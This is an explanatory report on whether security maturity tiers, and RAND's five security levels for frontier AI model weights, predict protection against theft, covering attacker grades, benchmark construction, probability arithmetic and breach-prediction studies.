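# Do security maturity tiers predict whether frontier AI model weights are protected?

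## Security tiers, maturity models and the protection of model weights

A security level for AI model weights rates how well a developer protects the files that hold a trained model. AI laboratories, outside evaluators and governments use these levels to compare developers and to decide how capable a model may become before its protection has to improve. They most often cite a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Computer security also has many older numbered scales, most of which measure something else.

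Suppose the head of security at an AI laboratory tells the board that the company is "at level 3". The board has to decide whether to train a more capable model on the same systems or spend a year, and a good deal of money, on better ones. A regulator told the same thing has to decide whether to demand more. Both need to know which scale the number belongs to and who assigned it. Even then, they still need to know whether the company would stop a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service that tried to steal the model next year.

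### What a thief gets, and why the owner cannot take it back

Model weights are the numerical values that a model learns in training from a very large number of examples and that determine how it turns an input into an output, according to NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. RAND (2024), which introduced the five-step scale, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs very little in comparison. The same study estimates under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, but still needs some computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

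A laboratory that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights on servers it controls. Customers send in text and receive answers, and the laboratory can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. NTIA discusses developers who publish their weights on purpose, but the consequences are the same after a theft. The developer can no longer withdraw access or see what people do with the model. Holders can share copies through file-sharing networks that no single party controls, and they can remove the safeguards with some further training.

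Stolen model weights can't be cancelled or reset like a stolen bank card or password, because the weights are themselves the valuable asset. A stolen copy loses some value as newer models overtake it, but it keeps every ability it had when it was stolen. RAND counts one certain leak and a second that is open to argument, both involving models that ranked among the strongest of their day, and cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

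### How attackers reach the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Most of them belong to a handful of broad routes.

- **Software flaws.** Attackers often use known flaws that the owner has not yet patched. The more capable ones also find or buy zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them.
- **Stolen credentials.** An attacker tricks an employee out of a password, or finds one that somebody left exposed, and then works up from that account to others with wider permissions.
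- **Suppliers.** A vendor may have access to the laboratory's systems, and its engineers build outside code into their own.
- **Physical access.** RAND's examples include a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.
- **People inside.** An insider is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it. Outsiders can recruit one through bribes or extortion, or can get a candidate of their own hired.

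The list also includes attacks that don't involve accessing the files. In distillation, for example, an attacker trains a second model to imitate the first by using the first model's answers as training data.

Security staff counter these routes with controls, which are individual security measures such as hardware login keys or limits on who may read the weights. Hardware keys defeat most password theft but do nothing about a bribed engineer who carries a valid key. More generally, RAND notes that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others. This makes it hard to sum up a laboratory's security in a single grade, since a laboratory can have excellent software defences but poor screening of new staff, and an attacker can choose which to target. State actors (intelligence services, military units or groups working for a government) have the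 widest choice of routes. They can combine several in one operation and take their time.

### Scales that grade an organisation's practices

A maturity tier is a grade for how completely and consistently an organisation carries out its security practices. An assessor checks the organisation's policies, system settings and records against a list of requirements, then gives the rating. The organisation can do this itself (a self-assessment), or an outside party can do it (an independent assessment).

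The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's three-level scheme for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information. The Department of War's *About CMMC* page lists 15 requirements for Level 1 and 110 for Level 2. Under the original plan, Level 2 had two versions, one with a self-assessment and one with certification by an accredited outside firm. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the US forces, prepared contract texts for both. The government's own assessors would assess companies at Level 3, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the phase that would have introduced the stricter versions. For now CMMC may require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and the department adds some government-led checks. Its chief information officer wants a scheme that depends less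 on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), and a task force is working on the reform.

Australia's Essential Eight covers eight groups of basic controls, among them patching, backups and limits on administrator accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, runs it and defines four levels, from Zero to Three. An outside party rates an organisation only where a government policy, a regulator or a contract requires it. The scheme is a hybrid, because the agency set the levels above Zero by the skill and persistence of the attackers they should hold off. The agency is replacing the scheme. It launched the successor, described in Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Essentials*, on 15 October 2026 and will maintain both during a transition. Organisations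 will report on their security area by area instead of moving up through levels, according to iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. Lisay (2026) told insurers in *Essential Eight maturity ratings will not carry over* that old ratings will not convert to the new scoring.

Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside US federal agencies, give their agencies a maturity rating every year. They use five levels, from "ad hoc" to "optimized", and usually treat the fourth as the mark of an effective programme. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, publishes the Zero Trust Maturity Model. In a zero trust network, systems check every request for access, including requests from inside. The model has four stages (Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal). Organisations assess their own stage, and CISA issues no certificate.

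### Scales that grade the examination of a product

Assurance levels apply to products such as firewalls, smart cards and devices that store encryption keys. They indicate how thoroughly evaluators examined the product before it went on sale.

Common Criteria is an international standard with seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Licensed laboratories evaluate products and national authorities certify them. At the lowest level, evaluators test whether the product functions as described. At the highest, the maker must also supply a mathematical treatment of the design. A higher level therefore means there is more evidence for the security functions the maker claims, but not necessarily that the product has more of them.

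FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. The standards agency NIST runs it with a Canadian counterpart, and accredited laboratories test each module against one of four levels. It fits the category less neatly than Common Criteria because the higher levels also require more of the module itself, especially resistance to physical tampering.

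AI laboratories buy products with both kinds of certificate. The certificate covers the product in the configuration tested, and whoever installs the product can still misconfigure it or leave an unencrypted copy of the weights on another server.

### Scales that name the attacker

RAND instead based its levels on the attackers a system should stop. It sorted attacking operations into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which run from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for a system that holds model weights. An SL1 system can likely thwart OC1 operations, an SL2 system OC2 operations, and so on. Each level applies to a system rather than a whole company, so one laboratory can hold an old model at SL2 and a new one at SL3.

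RAND also published a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum controls that experts think such a system needs. Some of these benchmarks include levels from maturity models. Those for SL1 to SL4 each include one of CISA's four zero-trust stages, in order, and the SL3 benchmark also lists CMMC Level 3 as something to implement in future. Calling a system "SL3" may therefore mean that it would stop the attackers in the definition, or only that it has the listed controls. RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". No official body awards the levels, so a laboratory assigns its own or an evaluator does.

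Several AI companies also have policies that match safety measures to a model's capabilities. These policies have their own numbered levels, sometimes called "AI safety levels", which can be confused with security tiers. The levels are based on how dangerous a model is, and the security each level implies depends on what the company has promised for such models.

The board that heard "level 3" could have heard any of the following:

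| Scheme | Range | What a "3" means |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC | 1 to 3 | The top level, for contractors who must guard against well-resourced intruders that stay in a network for a long time |
| Essential Eight | 0 to 3 | The top level, with adaptive attackers in view who rely little on public tools |
| Inspectors general's ratings | 1 to 5 | "Consistently implemented": staff follow the policies, but the agency lacks measures of how well they work |
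| Zero Trust Maturity Model | Four named stages | "Advanced", one stage below the top |
| Common Criteria | EAL1 to EAL7 | "Methodically tested and checked" |
| FIPS 140 | 1 to 4 | The module detects physical tampering, responds to it and identifies each operator |
| RAND's security levels | SL1 to SL5 | The system can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders |

### From a grade to a forecast

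Predictive validity is the degree to which a rating predicts the later outcome it is meant to predict. For example, restaurant inspectors check things like refrigerator temperature and the state of the chopping boards, then assign a hygiene grade, which diners treat as a forecast of their risk of food poisoning. To test that forecast, a city could record every restaurant's grade in January and count the restaurants that had an outbreak by December. If 1% of the A restaurants and 5% of the B restaurants had one, the grade would have predictive validity. If the figure were 3% for both, it would have none, even if every inspector had recorded the kitchen's condition accurately.

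Counting outbreaks can mislead if the restaurants differ in other ways. An A restaurant that serves ten times as many meals as a B restaurant may have more outbreaks even though each meal is safer. The problem is worse for AI laboratories, because the one with the most valuable model probably attracts the most capable attackers. A fair test of whether security levels predict resistance to intrusion would compare systems at different levels against similar attackers over a similar period.

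How valid a security scale needs to be depends on the decision it informs. An investor comparing two laboratories may only need the ranking to be right, meaning that theft by the same attackers is less likely at SL4 than at SL3. A regulator deciding whether a dangerous model may be stored at SL3 needs something closer to a rate, such as how many of a hundred serious attempts by criminal groups would succeed. A scale can rank the levels correctly without providing that rate.

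RAND's definitions imply forecasts. Saying that a system is at SL3 means that an attempt by a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee to steal the weights will probably fail. A maturity tier includes no such prediction, so a reader who treats one as a forecast is adding an assumption. In either case, somebody has to check the forecast against events, and waiting for real thefts is a harmful way to do it. One alternative is to use a red team, people hired or assigned to attack an organisation as a real adversary would, to find out which attacks succeed.

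A security scale can be useful even if nobody knows how often systems at each level lose their weights. RAND offers its benchmarks largely to help security teams calibrate their security and find concrete next steps. The benchmarks should inform a team's decisions, not replace them. A laboratory that has met the SL2 benchmarks can see from the SL3 list that it should, among much else, cut the number of people with access to the weights and have them work through software that makes the weights hard to copy. The list helps the laboratory prioritise the work and justify the budget. It also gives people at different organisations a common vocabulary, which RAND thought necessary because they can otherwise have very different ideas of what good security requires.

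## How the five security levels for model weights were built and what they predict

In 2024 there were almost no thefts of model weights to study, so RAND built its five levels mainly from the judgement of people who defend computer systems, attack them or work at AI companies. Experts scored how feasible each way of stealing weights was for each of the five grades of attack operation, and RAND used the scores to sort security controls into levels. The experts scored attacks on an ordinary technology company but not on a system that already had the SL3 or SL4 controls, which limits what a level can predict.

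### The experts and the attackers they had in mind

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models of the day, and eight of those were senior security staff. Four others had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government information-security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half the group had therefore worked at a frontier AI company, which helps make the levels realistic, but many of them also had an employer that would have to pay for whatever the levels required. RAND warns that including a recommendation in the study does not mean every expert supported it.

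Attackers differ in money, skill, staff, infrastructure and prior access. RAND reduced these differences to one scale, on which attackers at each grade have every ability of those at lower grades. The figures in the table come from the 2024 definitions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted those definitions when it extended the scheme.

| Grade | Comparable team | Time | Budget | Examples |
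|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
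| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations a leading state cares about most |

A grade describes an operation, not the organisation behind it. A capable hacking group that spreads its attacks across thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation, even if it could mount a much more capable attack on a single target. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

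OC3 awkwardly combines insiders with criminal syndicates. A disgruntled researcher does not have a team of ten or a million dollars, but may already have a login to the systems that hold the weights. RAND grouped the two because a robust defence against either costs about the same, but it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A laboratory could therefore be well protected against one group but not the other. The SL3 benchmark addresses this by including the measures for both.

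### Scoring the attacks

RAND drew its 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, mostly from published work and the experts' suggestions. It included a vector in the final list if it found that someone had used it successfully in the real world. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

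The experts scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each grade of attacker. They saw draft scores, proposed changes and then debated the scores in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each published score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. RAND overruled experts when the evidence plainly contradicted them, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. These corrections mostly raise scores, because a lack of documented attacks doesn't prove that an attack is infeasible.

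RAND gave the experts a precise account of what they were estimating. A score represents, roughly, the likelihood that a single operation of the given grade could carry out the attack, under these assumptions:

- The victim is an average technology company with SL1 protections. If the attack is a way of defeating one particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the victim has that defence too.
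- The attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. It need not obtain them.
- The attacker is whichever member of the grade is best at that attack, and has to be willing to accept the cost and risk as well as able to do it.
- The score applies to conditions at the time, and RAND expected some of the scores to change substantially.

A high score therefore does not necessarily mean that theft is likely. Obtaining an engineer's password, for example, is scored as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if three more barriers remain.

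### How a control gets its level

RAND's basic rule puts a control in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the vector the control blocks. For example, if a vector scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, the controls against it belong in the SL3 benchmark. If the OC3 score were 1, they would belong in SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1 through OC3 and higher for one or both of the state grades, OC4 and OC5. These vectors account for some of the jump in difficulty between SL3 and SL4.

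The rule determines whether a control belongs in a benchmark but not how well the control has to work, because a score of 2 has the same effect as a score of 5. RAND then adjusted the lists by hand, over several rounds with the experts, to account for controls that depend on one another and the need for a second barrier when the first fails. It describes this stage as a process of engagement and compromise, not a formula.

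A theft forecaster would want to know how often an OC3 operation succeeds against a system with every SL3 control in place. RAND's scores don't include that rate because they are for attacks on a hypothetical target with SL1 protections. The SL3 list is based on the experts' collective opinion that a system needs at least those controls to meet the SL3 definition. The list is therefore better for exposing a shortfall than for proving that a system is safe. Experts would expect a laboratory that lacks half the controls to fall short of SL3, but a laboratory that has all of them has met only an estimated minimum.

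A reasonable defence of this method is that it can account for attacks that never became public. Several of RAND's national-security interviewees said this was true of the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about. A count of publicly known attacks would omit these and make states look less dangerous than they are. People who have worked on such operations can correct for the omission, though outsiders can't check how well they do it.

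### What the levels require

An SL1 system "can likely thwart amateur attempts". A company meets much of the SL1 benchmark by using modern devices and a large cloud provider. It encrypts the weights, logs who opens them, requires a second proof of identity at login and installs software updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases. The security team may be one person.

An SL2 system can likely thwart "most professional opportunistic efforts". The weights stay on servers, never on laptops. Staff who work with them log in with hardware keys, and an accredited outside firm has to test the system before the company considers it secure. Most of the work at this level is applying ordinary security measures everywhere. The definition leaves out insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system.

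SL3 adds insiders and criminal syndicates to the attackers considered. Staff have to reach the weights through software that makes copying hard, or work with them in a room where the computers have no outside connections. RAND suggests limits of 20 people who can copy the weights, 50 who have direct access in the isolated room, and 100 who can run their own code on the weights under a strict limit on output. The company also hires an elite red team and gives it the system's design and source code, plus an employee's login. The security team has at least two dozen people, or 5% of the company's headcount if that is more.

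At SL4 the attackers are intelligence agencies, and RAND no longer relies on software alone at the critical points. Its benchmark keeps the weights in a physically separate setup, from a single server to a whole data centre, with special-purpose hardware handling every connection to the outside. It also includes confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read. The security staff numbers about 100, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level operations.

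The hardware at SL4 also limits how much data can leave. RAND's example is a yearly limit equal to 5% of the size of the weights, so a thief who reached the limit every year would need 20 years to take them all. A thief may not need them all, because compressed copies of models still perform well and part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous abilities. In its advice on output limits for SL3, RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the stored size. On that assumption, the theft would take about two years under the same 5% limit, and a patient intelligence service could wait that long. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

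An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions. The weights stay either on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave each month, or inside purpose-built devices that can run a model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI models. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and staff may not break a security rule even to repair a failed product.

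RAND wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attackers, but for SL5 it wrote only that somebody could plausibly claim this. The SL5 wording describes the strength of an argument more than the odds of an attack succeeding. The word "most" appears at SL2, SL4 and SL5 but not at SL3, although nothing suggests that RAND expected an SL3 system to stop every syndicate. Read literally, a system that will "likely" stop "most" operations might have a 60% chance of stopping 60% of them, which is less protection than most boards would expect from SL4.

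In 2024 RAND stated that SL5 was not achievable. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Several items on the SL5 list still had to be developed, and RAND expected that laboratories would need help from the national-security community to implement them all.

### Older schemes inside the benchmarks

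The benchmarks include requirements from CISA's zero-trust stages, CMMC Level 3, and several other existing government or industry schemes.

| Level | CISA zero-trust stage | Other requirements brought in |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Traditional | |
| SL2 | Initial | NIST's framework for secure software development |
| SL3 | Advanced | NIST SP 800-171, and CMMC Level 3 once final |
| SL4 | Optimal | FedRAMP High, and SLSA Level 3 for all software |
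| SL5 | No further stage | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI |

NIST SP 800-171 lists security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, and High is its strictest tier. SLSA grades how well software makers guard against tampering while they build a program. Top Secret/SCI covers intelligence that the US government restricts to people with special clearance, who must view it in rooms built for that purpose.

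Contractors, cloud providers and government agencies have worked under several of these schemes for years, often while capable attackers tried to break in, so their record is evidence about RAND's levels. If contractors that met NIST SP 800-171 regularly lost data to criminal groups, the other controls on the SL3 list would have to provide more of the protection that defines SL3. This evidence is indirect, because each benchmark is cumulative and includes many controls that the older schemes lack, but there is even less evidence about model weights themselves.

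RAND adopted requirements from government security programs but left out the official inspections. It wants SL3 systems to have the measures in CMMC Level 3, but says it does not mean to imply the assessment that goes with them. SL4 systems need controls comparable to FedRAMP High but no FedRAMP certificate, and SL5 systems need no government accreditation. From SL2 upwards, an outside firm must review and test the system, but no official body has to confirm that the laboratory has the listed controls. The SL5 requirement for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6" can't be followed as printed, because that standard has only four levels.

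None of this contradicts RAND's stated aims. RAND cautions that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, even where they cite standards, which it included only to help calibrate measures against likely results. A later RAND report studied how regulators get companies to follow security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors. It found that a working regime needs capable institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. The 2024 benchmarks supply draft requirements and call for outside testing, but they don't assign anyone to check or enforce compliance.

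### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks. At SL3 they disagreed about details, and some wanted slightly more while others wanted slightly less. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, including the most capable states, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

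These positions lead to very different forecasts for the same laboratory. On the optimistic view, a system with the SL3 controls would probably withstand a top-priority attack by a leading state, while on the pessimistic view such an attack would probably succeed even against a system with all the SL5 controls. A compromise between the two can produce a sensible list of controls, but the list doesn't show how much the experts disagreed about the odds of an attack succeeding.

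In their feasibility scores, experts again agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. They were fairly close on ordinary hacking, such as stolen passwords and software flaws, but far apart on physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks and human spies. States are the attackers most able to use those routes, so the levels that matter most for national security are based on the least agreement.

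The experts disagreed about particular controls too. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a laboratory cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others found that unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on output extremely useful, while others considered them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND notes that the experts found it easier to agree on which controls to include than on which ones contribute most to security. This makes partial compliance very hard to interpret, because a laboratory with 80% of the SL4 controls may be missing either trivial controls or essential ones.

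### The 2026 extensions

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposed a national effort to reach the top level, SL5. The most detailed attempt so far to specify that level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), sets out measures that take years to prepare, so that by 2028 or 2029 laboratories can reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

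The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that US government bodies and their suppliers already use. An overlay lists only what to add to the catalogue or change in it. The draft places the weights in enclaves within a network with no outside connections, and each enclave stays in one building. Transfers between enclaves above a set bandwidth have to be made on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could rule out training a model across several sites, and that they don't know whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough to allow it. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

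In this draft, the laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its facilities. An SL5 rating would therefore be a self-assessment, at the level where a mistaken rating could do the most harm. The draft also doesn't yet offer evidence about how well SL5 works. It describes what to build over the next few years, and nobody can count losses from SL5 systems until a group of them exists.

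Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, and defined five levels for protecting them. An engineer can pass on some of these insights in a short conversation, so protecting them depends more on people than protecting a large file does. A laboratory may hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Because "SL4" alone is now ambiguous, they use the labels WSL for weights and ISL for insights.

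They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the 2024 study. The experts judged how feasible each attack was and how well the proposed measures would counter it. The difference between the two, called the gap score, showed where a level looked too weak or too strong. This partly addresses the weakness in the 2024 method because it compares attackers with the defences meant to stop them, but both judgements are still expert opinion. The study cites real cases of theft and espionage to show that attackers use these routes, but it didn't compare losses at organisations with stronger and weaker protection. As of December 2026, neither extension has tested the levels against outcomes.

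### Turning a level into a checkable prediction

"This system is at SL3" means that a certain class of attacker will "likely" fail to steal the model's weights. A checkable prediction also needs a period, a number of attempts and a probability. It should also define what counts as a loss, since an attacker may steal only part of the weights or an older version. A complete prediction might read: "During 2027, up to five OC3 operations will target this model, and each has at most a 10% chance of copying the full weights."

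Leaving out the time period greatly changes what a security level means. An OC4 operation can last a year, so a system that nobody has broken into after three months may be only a quarter of the way through its first serious attack. A laboratory that stores a model for three years also gives attackers more time to find new flaws than one that deletes it after six months.

The number of attempts is harder to estimate. Laboratories can count only the attacks they detect, and RAND notes that most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. The number also depends on how attractive the model is and how many groups have the necessary skill. Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable. RAND grades an operation by what it is comparable to, so a small gang whose tools let it work like ten experienced professionals counts as OC3. If Nevo is right, an SL3 system could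 be as strong as it was in 2024 and still face many more of the operations it is supposed to stop.

The probability has to refer to something definite as well. If an SL3 system will "likely" thwart a syndicate, the word could apply to each operation or to the whole period in which the laboratory stores the model. RAND's feasibility scores refer to single operations, and it warns that the chance of at least one success is higher when there are many. The arithmetic is simple. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *n* operations and their results are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

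1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system stops 90% of operations (*p* = 0.1) and faces five, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 41%.

| Share of operations the system stops | Chance of theft, 1 operation | 5 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

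A system that stops nine attacks out of ten will probably have lost the weights after 20 attacks, even though most people would say it "likely thwarts" its attackers. To keep the total risk from five attacks below 10%, a laboratory needs about a 98% chance of stopping each one, and for 20 attacks it needs about 99.5%. Two laboratories at the same level, with equally good defences, can therefore have very different chances of losing their weights because one attracts more attacks.

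### When attempts are not independent

The formula is correct only if every operation has the same chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out. In practice, operations against one laboratory encounter the same software, staff and mistakes. Suppose that nine in ten systems with a given rating stop every attacker, while the tenth has a flaw that every attacker finds. Systems with that rating still stop 90% of operations on average, but five operations against the same system now have a 10% chance of producing a theft, because they either all fail or all succeed.

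Reality probably lies between these extremes. If half the systems stop 98% of operations and half stop 82%, the average is again 90%, and the chance of a theft in five attempts is 36%. As long as each system's odds stay fixed between attempts, uncertainty about its true strength brings the figure below the 41% from the formula. This uncertainty also makes early results more informative, because one successful attack suggests that the system is among the weak ones and that the next attack is more than 10% likely to succeed.

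The chance of success may change between attempts, however. Attackers learn from failures, and groups working for the same government can share what they find. If the chance rises from 10% on the first attempt to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% on the next four, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 68%. Defenders also learn from the attempts they notice. If the chance of success instead falls from 10% to 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%, that figure is 27%. So good detection can matter as much as a strong initial defence.

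Independence also matters within a single attack. RAND calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Suppose each of two layers fails against 30% of operations. If the failures are independent, 9% of operations get through both. If both layers run on software with the same undiscovered flaw, the figure may be close to 30%. Shared weaknesses can therefore make each attack more likely to succeed, even though they can also make repeated attacks less dangerous than the formula implies. A laboratory that counts its layers without checking what they have in common may badly overestimate the share of attacks it can stop.

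Checking even a modest prediction takes many attacks. A system that stops 90% of operations will get through five of them without a theft 59% of the time, and one that stops only 80% will do so 33% of the time, so an observer who sees five attacks fail can hardly tell which of the two systems was attacked. To be 95% confident that a system stops at least 90% of operations, the observer would have to see 29 independent ones fail in a row. At SL4, by RAND's definition of the attackers, that would mean 29 teams of 100 people, each team working for a year, with a combined budget of up to $290 million.

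## Whether security ratings and controls track breaches in ordinary organisations

Organisations with better security ratings generally have fewer malware infections and make fewer insurance claims. This evidence comes from ordinary companies, which criminals attack often enough for researchers to count the incidents. The studies mostly examine overall scores and individual controls, and none of the main ones tests whether an organisation at tier 4 of a maturity model suffers fewer breaches than one at tier 2. Nearly all the attacks they count were opportunistic crime.

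### Why a count of breaches can mislead

Comparing the number of breaches that strong and weak organisations report can mislead, because strong organisations detect more of their intrusions. Suppose a mature firm suffers 5 intrusions in a year and detects 80% of them, while a weak firm suffers 15 and detects 20%. The mature firm would report 4 and the weak firm 3, so the mature firm would look slightly less secure even though it had a third as many intrusions. Dividing each firm's count by its detection rate would give the true figures, but nobody knows that rate because nobody can count the intrusions a firm missed.

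Better security probably affects detection in this way. The UK's science and technology department, DSIT, commissioned a survey of organisations that hold or once held Cyber Essentials, a government certificate for basic security. In the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), 64% of them agreed that certification had made them better at identifying common, unsophisticated attacks.

Attacks also lead firms to spend more on security. A company that loses its customer records in March may have excellent controls by December, and a survey covering that year will record both. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, note that for this reason the available data often show more attacks at firms with more precautions.

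Some organisations are more exposed to attack than others. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that compared security measures with real outcomes. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, such as phishing sites. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Banks invest in the best controls but still suffer many attacks, because criminals target them for their money.

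Researchers who rely on public records miss most incidents, because organisations tend to announce a breach only if an outsider has noticed it or the law requires it. Researchers may therefore count many breached organisations as unbreached, and organisations with a legal duty to report will look less secure than those without one.

Surveys have a different weakness, because the same person often rates a firm's security and reports its breaches. Suppose 200 firms have identical security and half were breached last year. At 100 of the firms, 50 of them breached, optimistic respondents call their firms mature, and half of those at breached firms forget the breach. At the other 100, also with 50 breached, respondents call their firms immature and report every breach. The survey would show breaches at 25% of the "mature" firms and 50% of the "immature" ones, although the two groups are equally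 secure.

Surveys by security vendors that find fewer breaches at mature firms are weak evidence. The vendors usually have products to sell to less mature firms, so they have little reason to publish a survey that found no difference. Optimistic answers also make mature firms look safer than they are, while better detection makes them look less safe because they find more of their breaches. Readers can't correct for these two errors without knowing which is larger.

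A better design follows the same organisations for several years to see whether their security practices predict later incidents. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows medium and large businesses and high-income charities, and is meant to link their practices to later incidents. In its fifth round, the share of organisations that reported following Cyber Essentials rose from 23% to 30%, while the share that reported an incident rose from 79% to 82%, according to ISMS.online's *Closing the resilience gap*. The controls may not have worked, attacks may have become more frequent, or organisations may have become better at noticing them, and these percentages alone are consistent with all three explanations.

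### Ratings made from outside the network

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring an organisation from the outside. Rating companies such as Bitsight scan the internet for badly configured servers, outdated software and signs of infected machines, then combine the results into a score. The organisation doesn't have to cooperate.

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tested whether measurements taken from outside an organisation could forecast breaches. They recorded 258 features of each organisation's network. Five were signs of mismanagement, such as invalid website certificates. Nearly all the others described spam, phishing and scanning traffic that came from the organisation's own machines during the previous two months, including how long each bout lasted. Using more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from mid-2013 to the end of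 2014, they trained a statistical model on the earlier ones and tested it on the later ones. The model flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident, and 10% of those that didn't.

Even with those figures, most of the organisations the model flags will not have an incident when incidents are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 organisations will have a reported incident in the coming year. The model flags 90 of them, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 that will have none, so only about one flagged organisation in 12 will have an incident. The share of victims in the data was far below 1%. If 10 organisations in 10,000 are victims, fewer than one flagged organisation in 100 will have an incident. The model still ranks organisations by risk very well. In the first example, a flagged organisation is about 74 times as likely to have an incident as an unflagged one. An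 insurer can make good use of that ranking, but it is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a particular company will lose its data.

Liu and colleagues also tested each group of features separately. The best predictor was how an organisation's bad traffic rose and fell over time, which depends on how quickly somebody cleans up an infected machine and whether the problem comes back. They suggest that this pattern reflects people and processes, which change more slowly than threats do. Maturity models grade much the same qualities, so the result lends some support to the idea behind them. The five signs of mismanagement were the worst predictor alone, but they contributed more than any other group when the model included every group.

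Most of the incidents were of a kind that would not worry a laboratory guarding its weights. The largest database included 368 attacks on web applications and only 16 cases of cyber-espionage. The researchers left out deliberate misuse by insiders and say their method isn't aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. The model did give a high risk score to Sony Pictures, which suffered such an attack in 2014, but that is only one case. It narrowly failed to predict the breach at the retailer Target, which came through a contractor.

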